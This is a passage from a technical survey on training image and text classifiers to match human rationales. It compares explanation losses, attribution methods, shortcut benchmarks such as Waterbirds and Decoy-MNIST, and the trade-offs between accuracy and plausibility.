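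Other measures of plausibility showed a similar but weaker effect. With guidance, pixels on the object outscored pixels outside it more often, but the overlap between the highlighted area and the object improved less. Guidance moved attribution onto the object but did not reliably make the map look like the object.

### When the maps and the behaviour disagree

Earlier experiments show that an improvement in one map can fail to carry over to another even when the model's behaviour has changed. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. This is an easier version of Decoy-MNIST than the one Heo and colleagues designed.

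They penalised input gradients on the square, Grad-CAM on the square, or both. Grad-CAM, a coarser attribution method, weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and sums them. The table gives test accuracy and the percentage of the square that each attribution method highlights, averaged over five runs.

| Measure | No explanation loss | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Both |
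|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Square highlighted, input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Square highlighted, integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| Square highlighted, Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Square highlighted, LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |

The gradient penalty removed the square from the maps of both gradient methods, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting conclude that correcting a model through one attribution method does not carry over to all the others. But accuracy reached 98.8 per cent, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares, so the network had almost stopped using the shortcut. The LIME maps make its remaining reliance on the square look greater than it was.

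*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result on real skin photographs, where the shortcut is again the coloured patch beside some benign lesions. Penalising Grad-CAM on the patches cut the highlighted share of the patch from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent. The share also fell for two methods not used in the penalty, from 33.2 to 11.9 per cent for input gradients and from 63.6 to 34.7 per cent for LIME.

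But accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4 per cent. When the benign test images had patches, accuracy was 93.0 per cent before guidance and 92.3 after. The advantage from the patches therefore shrank only from 4.6 to 3.9 points, although benign images with patches may also be easier for other reasons. An experimenter looking only at the maps would have judged this correction a success and the one on digits incomplete.

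#### Marking the shortcut instead of the object

The 2022 experiments also show that a gradient penalty can help by much more than the 1.6 points in Dembinsky and colleagues' results. On Fashion-MNIST clothing with the same grey squares, it raised test accuracy from 58.3 to 89.4 per cent, about the same as training without squares (89.1). The position of the penalised region mattered. On the digits, penalising the square raised accuracy by 19.9 points, while penalising an arbitrary region raised it by only 3.3.

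There, the marks covered only the shortcut, not everything outside the object. The backgrounds were black, the penalty applied to gradients that were not scaled to sum to one, and λ was 10 or 100. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Rewarding Grad-CAM attribution on the clothing left accuracy at 58.2 per cent. This fits the view that suppressing a known shortcut is easier than correcting a classifier by marking the right evidence. The result is fragile, though, because marking only half of each item raised accuracy by 21 points.

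### More faithful maps and better behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps became more faithful. They replaced 5 per cent of an image's pixels at a time with the average colour, once starting from the most relevant pixels on the map and once from the least relevant. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. (For LIME and SHAP, they replaced whole segments.) They combined the two runs into a *decaying degradation score*:

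$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^{3}$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after *i* steps of removing the most relevant pixels, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the equivalent for the least relevant pixels. The weights $w_i$ shrink quickly, so the early steps count most.

No objective consistently raised DDS. Alignment and Invariance sometimes raised it for gradient maps, but less reliably than they raised importance mass. Sufficiency often lowered it for ResNet18. For example, with a background shortcut at *p* = 0.95, Sufficiency improved accuracy on scrambled images and foreground preference but lowered DDS for all six attribution methods.

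#### The strong-patch case

The measures conflict most clearly for ResNet18 with a patch at *p* = 0.95 and all four objectives together. Accuracy on scrambled images rose, the classifier did better with the object alone and worse with the patch alone, and its maps moved onto the clothing. The correction worked by all these measures, but DDS fell for every attribution method.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance changed the maps more than it changed the classifier's behaviour. For example, a map might now put nearly all its weight on a shirt while the prediction still depends partly on the patch. When the test removes the most relevant pixels first, the patch stays in the image longer and helps preserve the prediction. When it removes the least relevant first, the patch disappears early and the prediction may change too soon. Both effects lower the score. Before guidance, the classifier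 was bad but the map was faithful to it, because the map highlighted the patch the classifier used.

The formula suggests that DDS could also fall after guidance because a shirt covers more pixels than a patch, even without a mismatch. Suppose pixels are removed in 20 steps, and removing the least relevant first changes both classifiers' predictions at step 16. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, the unguided classifier might lose the patch it relies on in the first step, which gives a DDS of about 5.5. The guided classifier might recognise the shirt from many pixels and keep its prediction for four steps, which gives about 2.3. The score more than halves even if both maps rank the pixels correctly. A change in DDS after guidance can therefore reflect how widely the evidence is spread as well as the quality of the map.

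The score measures only whether the map matches the classifier's sensitivity to one way of altering images, so a high score also doesn't show that the evidence is the right kind.

### Whether guidance is worth using

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that, despite these results, explanation losses can still be useful when the target has a causal basis. Their example is a model that finds the tips of cracks in materials, with target maps derived from the physical stress around the crack. They object to treating any plausible human marking as the truth about how a model should decide. They see agreement with the rationale as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it directly.

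In these experiments, a program pasted in every object, so the object masks are as accurate as a rationale can be. Poor annotation therefore cannot explain why the explanation losses changed the models' behaviour so little. A more likely cause is that the attribution maps are only weakly linked to that behaviour.

The most important limit of these experiments is that they used only plain gradients for guidance. This choice followed Ying and colleagues, who had found plain gradients the best of several signals, but the results do not show how well attention, attention rollout or Grad-CAM would have worked as training targets. The four penalty weights were also not tuned jointly for the combined objective, and the synthetic shortcuts are simpler than most real ones.

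Results for Grad-CAM are more encouraging in *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained six networks on three ordinary image datasets so that their Grad-CAM maps would favour the object and avoid the rest of the image. The paper reports much closer agreement with the masks, faithfulness more than 35 per cent better than with earlier methods, and equal or better accuracy. These datasets have no planted shortcut, so the accuracy figures cannot show whether the networks stopped relying on one.

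### Better localisation without better generalisation

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to show that correcting a network's saliency maps would correct its errors. Their results on a synthetic task roughly supported this. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer during training. In the test images, the box switched corners. An unguided network learned to rely on the box and got the test images completely wrong, with a classification AUC of 0. Guided networks whose maps avoided the box did better, and across training runs, better maps went with better classification.

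They then created shortcuts in real chest X-rays. In the enlarged-heart task, 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from one collection of X-rays and 10 per cent from another, and the test data reversed these proportions. In the pneumonia task, they did the same with images taken from the front and from the back. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes drawn around the signs of disease.

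The table compares four kinds of guidance with ordinary training. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the copy and the full image. The last method trains only on the shuffled copies. Overlap is the area shared by the gradient map and the mask, divided by the area that either covers.

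| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the heart task, training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC but did not improve the maps. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps got slightly worse. GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Across the X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC, and they came to doubt that attribution maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

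Viviano and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may also lie inside the masks. Two hospitals' X-rays can differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can look in the right place and still recognise the hospital. A colour tint that covers the clothing poses the same problem. But a mask can exclude a box in the corner, which would explain why maps and accuracy improved together only in the synthetic task. They caution that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

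## How much accuracy closer agreement with rationales costs

Planted shortcuts test whether guidance changes what a classifier relies on. Anyone deciding whether to use guidance also needs to know how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. The drop depends on how closely the model is trained to match human rationales, so a single figure for a method can mislead.

### The frontier between accuracy and agreement

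Let φ(*e*) be the lowest classification loss a network can reach when its explanation loss is at most *e*. A smaller *e* leaves fewer networks to choose from, so φ can only stay the same or rise as *e* falls. Joint training minimises φ(*e*) + λ*e*, and if φ is smooth, the minimum is where

$$\varphi'(e)=-\lambda$$

Training therefore adds up to λ units of classification loss for each unit of explanation loss it removes, where λ is the penalty weight. Suppose φ(*e*) = 0.20 + 0.004/*e*. A weight of 0.4 gives an explanation loss of 0.10 and a classification loss of 0.24. Raising the weight to 1.6 gives 0.05 and 0.28, and raising it to 6.4 gives 0.025 and 0.36. Each halving of the explanation loss adds twice as much classification loss as the one before.

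A sweep over many weights traces this curve, called the *frontier*. Researchers usually plot accuracy against agreement and keep the *Pareto-optimal* networks. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

Comparing methods at only one explanation-loss weight (λ) each can give the wrong ranking. Suppose method A reaches 80 per cent accuracy with an agreement of 0.60, and method B reaches 77 per cent with 0.70, so neither is better on both measures. With a larger λ, A might reach 79 per cent and 0.72, which is better than B on both. The same λ also has different effects in different methods, because their explanation losses have different scales.

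Even a full sweep of λ can miss part of the frontier. For example, suppose three networks have explanation losses of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 and classification losses of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.20. None of them beats another on both losses, but no value of λ gives the middle one the lowest weighted sum of the two losses, because it lies above the straight line between the other two when the losses are plotted against each other.

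A small loss of accuracy is also ambiguous, because a network that games the attribution method can raise its agreement with rationales without changing its predictions. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, for example, constrained training on top-layer attention did not lower F1 on SST but barely changed most of the held-out maps. Readers therefore need results from a held-out attribution method or a behavioural test to interpret a frontier between accuracy and agreement.

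### Four attribution methods on photographs

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) has the widest comparison in images. It uses two sets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, and the classifier has to name every kind of object in each picture. The rationales are boxes drawn around the objects, so they include some background.

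They combined four attribution methods with four explanation losses and applied them at several depths of the network. For each combination, they trained with three penalty weights and evaluated the network after every epoch. They then used validation data to choose each combination's Pareto-optimal networks and reported those networks' results on test data.

The first method is input times gradient, applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. The second is integrated gradients, applied to a ResNet-50 without constant terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same along the line from a baseline of zeros to the image. The integral therefore equals input times gradient and needs only one backward pass.

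The third method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet, the classifier averages that layer's output over all positions before a final linear step, so the gradient is the same at every position. This makes Grad-CAM equivalent to input times gradient at that layer with negative scores set to zero, and Rao and colleagues got very similar results from the two methods.

#### B-cos networks

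The fourth method needs a different kind of network, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022. An ordinary unit computes *w* · *x*, the product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit keeps *w* at length one and computes

$$\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1}\,(w\cdot x)$$

where cos(*x*, *w*) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With *B* = 2 and an input of length one, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.09. An ordinary unit would give 0.9 and 0.3. A B-cos unit can respond strongly only when its weights closely match the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

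Once the cosines are known, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of all the layers combine into a single matrix *W*(*x*). The output for class *k* is then a sum over the input values:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i W_k(x)_i\,x_i$$

Each term is one input value's score, and the scores add up exactly to the output. Like DecompX, this method divides up the actual output. It doesn't predict how the output would change if the picture changed, because *W*(*x*) would change too. The existing software treated *W*(*x*) as fixed when it computed maps, so Rao and colleagues had to write a differentiable version for training.

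#### The energy loss

Rao and colleagues measured agreement with the *energy-based pointing game* (EPG), which is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. They also proposed it as a training target:

$$\text{EPG}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,A_i^{+}}{\sum_i A_i^{+}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}=-\text{EPG}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A_i^{+}$ is the attribution with negative values set to zero. If the positive attributions add up to 8 inside the box and 2 outside, EPG is 0.8 and the loss is −0.8.

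The energy loss is one less than the Invariance loss used in the clothing experiments, so both reward the same changes to a given map. Dembinsky and colleagues raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average using that loss or Alignment on plain gradients.

#### What the frontiers look like

Of the four losses, the energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 in every configuration. The table shows VOC results, in per cent, for networks guided with this loss at the input layer.

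| Attribution method | EPG | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 55.8 | 69.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| B-cos | 71.7 | 79.4 |

B-cos is clearly the best target here, but the ten-point gap in F1 should be interpreted cautiously. For the other two methods, the table shows the highest EPG they reached, at the end of the frontier where F1 tends to be lowest. Each row also uses a different network, so the table compares pairs of networks and attribution methods. B-cos maps already had the highest EPG before guidance.

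At the final layer, guidance worked for every type of network. Some networks improved on both measures, including one without constant terms that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. But in general, higher agreement came with lower F1. Rao and colleagues explain that if bicycles often appear with people in both the training and test photographs, a person is useful evidence for a bicycle, and guidance discourages the network from using that evidence.

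Guidance can work with few annotated images. With boxes on 1 per cent of the training images, about 25, it raised EPG by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. Boxes on 10 per cent of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

### Birds on the wrong background

The VOC and COCO results show only how maps and F1 change together. To test whether a network stopped using the background, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training data, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test data, half of each kind appear on the other background. They had boxes for a random 1 per cent of the training images.

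The table shows accuracy on waterbirds on land, the hardest group, after training with the energy loss. Figures are percentages averaged over four runs (two for the unguided networks).

| Network and attribution method | Unguided | Guided at the input | Guided at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, input times gradient | 53.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 |
| Without constant terms, integrated gradients | 38.6 | 49.2 | 54.2 |
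| B-cos | 43.4 | 56.1 | 53.1 |

Guidance at the input raised the B-cos network's accuracy from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the same guidance lowered accuracy on this group, but guidance at the final layer raised it by 7 points. All but one of the guided results have standard deviations of about 3 to 6 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

These gains are real but modest. With two classes, 56.1 per cent is only slightly better than guessing. The same network classified 96.6 per cent of waterbirds on water correctly, so it still relied heavily on the background. This experiment chose its networks using validation images with the same perfect correlation as the training data, unlike the experiments that tuned on images with a scrambled or misleading shortcut, so the gain did not depend on knowing the shortcut in advance.

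A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence that the boxes changed the network's behaviour. Rao and colleagues asked the network to classify the background instead of the bird and marked everything outside the box as the rationale. The two tasks have identical labels during training, because every waterbird is on water. When guided towards the background, the B-cos network answered "land" for 62.8 per cent of waterbirds on land and "water" for the other 37.2 per cent. When guided towards the bird, it gave the corresponding answer, "waterbird", for 56.1 per cent. Only the marks differed between the two tasks in training, so a general effect such as less overfitting cannot explain the 19-point difference.

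### Why deep guidance may carry over in images

To save computation, Rao and colleagues also guided B-cos networks at intermediate and final layers, then checked the attribution maps at the input. Guidance at one middle layer improved the input maps about as much as guidance at the input, and training was 1.7 times as fast. Ferreira and colleagues found that supervising top-layer attention in text models did not similarly improve most of the maps they checked.

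Neither study tested why, but the architectures suggest possible reasons. In a convolutional network, each position in a deep layer mostly contains information from the nearby part of the picture, although late layers can in principle draw on all of it. If guidance removes the contributions of positions outside the box, it also removes most of what came from pixels outside it. Information mixes between positions much more easily in a transformer, where any position can take in information from any other. This is how the toy network could satisfy a top-layer loss while relying on word *b*.

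Another likely reason is that the maps measure different things. A B-cos or Grad-CAM map at a deep layer includes the effect of everything between that layer and the chosen class, whereas top-layer attention leaves out the value vectors and the classification head.

The checks may explain part of the contrast. Boxes cover large areas, so information can spread to neighbouring pixels and stay inside the box, whereas in text a shift of one word can move it from a marked word to an unmarked one. The input maps of a B-cos network also come from the same method as its deep maps, so they are a less independent check on those maps than DecompX is on attention. But the Waterbirds results for the ordinary ResNet-50 do not depend on maps, and in those results guidance clearly worked better at the final layer.

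### Guidance signals in visual question answering

Ying and colleagues compared a wider range of attribution methods as training targets, using questions about computer-generated scenes. Besides attention and gradients, they tried *leave-one-out*, which removes one object at a time and records the change in output, and *keep-one-in*, which removes everything except one object. They also developed a differentiable version of SHAP for use in training.

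Such methods normally need at least one extra run of the network for every object. Ying and colleagues avoided this by scoring only a few objects per picture at each training step, since the network still receives many corrections over the course of training.

The table gives accuracy on validation questions with Alignment as the only added loss, at the best computing budget tried for each signal. The last column shows how faithful each method's maps were in a network trained with random parts of the input hidden.

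| Guidance signal | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 71.1 | 20.5 |
| Input gradient | 71.0 | 12.7 |
| Expected gradients | 71.8 | 12.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 71.1 | 14.3 |
| Keep-one-in | 71.2 | 22.4 |
| SHAP | 71.2 | 2.9 |

The accuracies are within 0.8 points of one another, and the study's confidence intervals for test accuracy on these scenes are about ±0.6 points. Expected gradients did not improve with more computation, scoring 71.8 with two extra passes through the network and 71.5 with thirty.

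The order also changed when Ying and colleagues combined all four of their losses. Input gradients, the lowest in the table, then gave 72.6 per cent, expected gradients 72.4 and keep-one-in 71.9. Keep-one-in gave the most faithful maps for these scenes but was the weakest of the three as a training target. As with rollout in text, a method's faithfulness to an ordinary network is a poor guide to how well it works as a target.

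These figures are weak evidence about gaming because the validation questions came from the same distribution as the training questions. They do show that guidance need not reduce in-distribution accuracy. On test questions from that distribution, the full method raised accuracy from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent for the generated scenes and from 51.8 to 54.8 per cent for one set of natural photographs. However, two of the method's four losses do not use an attribution map.

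### Rationales that leave out what the classifier needs

Strict agreement can cost accuracy simply because the marked words are not enough to determine the label. One way to measure this is to show a classifier the rationale and nothing else. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, did this with BERT on three tasks:

- *MultiRC*, which asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is right
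- *FEVER*, which asks whether a Wikipedia excerpt supports or refutes a claim
- *E-SNLI*, the natural language inference data with marked words

On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT classifier was right 68 per cent of the time with the full passage and 74 per cent with only the sentences that annotators had marked as the rationale. So the rationales are useful overall, because they remove distracting text. But of the 26 per cent of examples that the classifier got wrong with only the rationale, it would have got 27 per cent right with the full passage. It therefore needed text the annotators hadn't marked for about 7 per cent of all examples.

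One FEVER example shows how this happens. The claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The excerpt mentions a deal with Warner Bros. and later states that Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The rationale leaves out the sentence about Wanda, which is the clearest evidence against the claim. The best classifier in the study selected that sentence and still got the label wrong, so restoring it is not always enough.

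#### Missing words cost more than extra ones

Carton and colleagues also dropped words at random from the MultiRC rationales. The rationales lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40 per cent of the words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and E-SNLI, dropping just 10 per cent of the words removed any advantage.

They then trained networks in two parts, an extractor that selects words and a predictor that sees only those words. This is stricter than an explanation loss, because the predictor cannot use the words that the extractor leaves out. The plain version penalises every wrongly selected or wrongly omitted word equally. The table compares it with BERT trained on labels alone and with the best variant they tried. Recall is the share of marked words that the extractor selects. All figures are in per cent.

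| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, best variant | Recall, plain | Recall, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 52.9 | 78.4 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 86.2 |

Plain supervision lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variants were 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points more accurate than ordinary BERT and agreed more closely with the rationales, so agreement and accuracy need not conflict. The gain on E-SNLI is not statistically significant. Each best variant was also chosen as the best of 72 trained networks (36 for E-SNLI), so the comparison favours it somewhat.

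On MultiRC and E-SNLI, the best variant gave extra weight to marked words that the extractor missed. All three best variants also left the unselected words visible and tagged each word as selected or not. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may then ignore the tags and use any word. So these variants probably regained part of the accuracy by relaxing the requirement to rely on the rationale.

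They also tried ignoring rationales when the classifier could not predict the right label from them. This had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because it left less data to learn from.

#### Sufficiency does not predict who benefits

If guidance lowers accuracy because the rationales are incomplete, a sufficiency test should predict which datasets will benefit from guidance. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried to confirm this on 14 text tasks with four models: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They added a loss on last-layer attention and compared each result with ordinary training over three runs.

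Average F1 rose in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. These 27 improvements, out of 56 combinations of model and task, are about as many as chance would produce. Only about 10 of them were consistent across runs. The largest improvement was in BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. The other three models did not improve on unfamiliar topics.

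Sufficiency did not predict these differences. BERT tended to gain more on tasks whose rationales were more sufficient on their own, but the correlation across six tasks (−0.49) could easily be due to chance. For individual texts, the pattern reversed, and the classifier was right more often when the context added a lot to the rationale.

Arithmetic explains part of that reversal. If the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of only 0.1 given the full text, subtracting the probability it assigns given the rationale alone cannot leave a difference above 0.1. The difference can therefore be large only when the classifier favours the correct label given the full text, regardless of how good the rationale is.

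Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on hate speech. Keeping every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words they all marked. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones.

### Trade-off curves for text

The fullest set of trade-off curves for text comes from Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They avoided attribution maps during training so that the network could not learn to adjust the map. Their extra loss shows the classifier the rationale alone and rewards it for giving the correct class a higher score than it gives for random words from the same text:

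$$-\ln\frac{e^{g(\text{rationale})}}{e^{g(\text{rationale})}+\sum_j e^{g(\text{random words }j)}}$$

Here *g* is the score for the correct class. If the rationale scores 2 and two random selections score 0 each, the loss is −ln(7.39/9.39), or 0.24. If all three score the same, the loss is ln 3, or 1.10.

This term has a weight between 0 and 1 in the total loss, and the classification loss has the remainder. An algorithm chose 30 weightings for each classifier to cover the whole frontier. Resck and colleagues then used LIME, which played no part in training, to measure agreement with the rationales as the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows the differences in accuracy and agreement, in percentage points, between the networks they picked as good compromises and ordinarily trained ones.

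| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech | Word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.10 |
| Movie reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| Movie reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Movie reviews | Word counts | +0.56 | +0.85 | +0.01 |
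| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | 0.00 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | Word counts | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.02 |

The trade-off between accuracy and agreement varies widely. On hate speech, a simple classifier based on weighted word counts lost more than 9 points of accuracy to gain 7 points of agreement, while on tweets all three classifiers improved slightly on both measures. Resck and colleagues picked these models by eye from plots of the test results, so the table makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it is.

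The gains in agreement are small, and comprehensiveness fell in six of the nine rows, so there is little sign that the predictions came to depend more on the highlighted words. One reason may be that Resck and colleagues trained only the final classification layer. They point out that removing a shortcut would probably require changing most of the network's weights. The curves therefore show the accuracy lost by reweighting features the network already has, and may be a poor guide to the accuracy lost by learning different ones.

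They also compared their method with a loss on BERT's last-layer attention, using all three hate speech classes. Their method was less accurate (66.5 per cent against 67.5) but agreed more closely with the human rationales (73.0 against 72.0).

### Weight outside the rationale and weight inside it

How much accuracy falls also depends on what the loss penalizes. Some losses penalize only attribution outside the rationale, while others also penalize uneven attribution inside it. The table uses an invented four-pixel image to compare the four losses that Rao and colleagues tested. The box covers the first two pixels, but the object fills only the first. Lower values are better.

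| Loss | Object only (1, 0.1, 0, 0) | Whole box (1, 1, 0, 0) | Box and background (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Squared attribution outside the box | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absolute error | 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy inside the box | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |

The first two losses are low for both maps that stay inside the box. Absolute error penalises the map that picks out the object almost as much as the one that spills into the background. Cross-entropy does not penalise the spill, so it does not discourage the network from using a shortcut outside the box.

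Results on real photographs were similar. Absolute error gave the best overlap between maps and boxes, as expected, because it rewards filling the box. With the energy loss, more of the attribution inside the box fell on the object itself. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50 per cent, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while those with absolute error got clearly worse.

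Attention losses for text often favor equal weight on the marked words too. Kamp and colleagues used a cross-entropy that compares each word's attention weight with a target of one for marked words and zero for the rest. Like the loss that Eilertsen and colleagues applied to a single head, it is lowest when the marked words receive equal attention. With four marked words, giving each of them 0.25 adds 5.5 to the loss, while giving one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each adds 13.8. The loss therefore pushes the network to treat the four words as equally important, even if one of them determines the label.

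Results in visual question answering favour losses that place some constraint on attributions inside the rationale. Alignment, which trains the attribution map to match the shape of the marked region, improved accuracy more than Invariance did. Ying and colleagues also gave random marks to one loss at a time within their full method. Accuracy under shifted answers fell from 43.8 to 39.6 per cent when Alignment received the random marks, but was 44.2 per cent when Invariance did, so the benefit of Invariance did not depend on where the marks were. When Ying and colleagues tested each loss alone, they used a different attribution method for each, which may explain part of the gap between the two losses in those tests.

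The better choice probably depends on how the annotations are wrong. A box around an object includes too much, so a loss that lets the network use any part of it does little harm. A few marked words in a long text often include too little, so a strict penalty on the other words removes evidence the classifier needs. For such rationales, Carton and colleagues' results suggest penalising missed words more heavily than extra ones.
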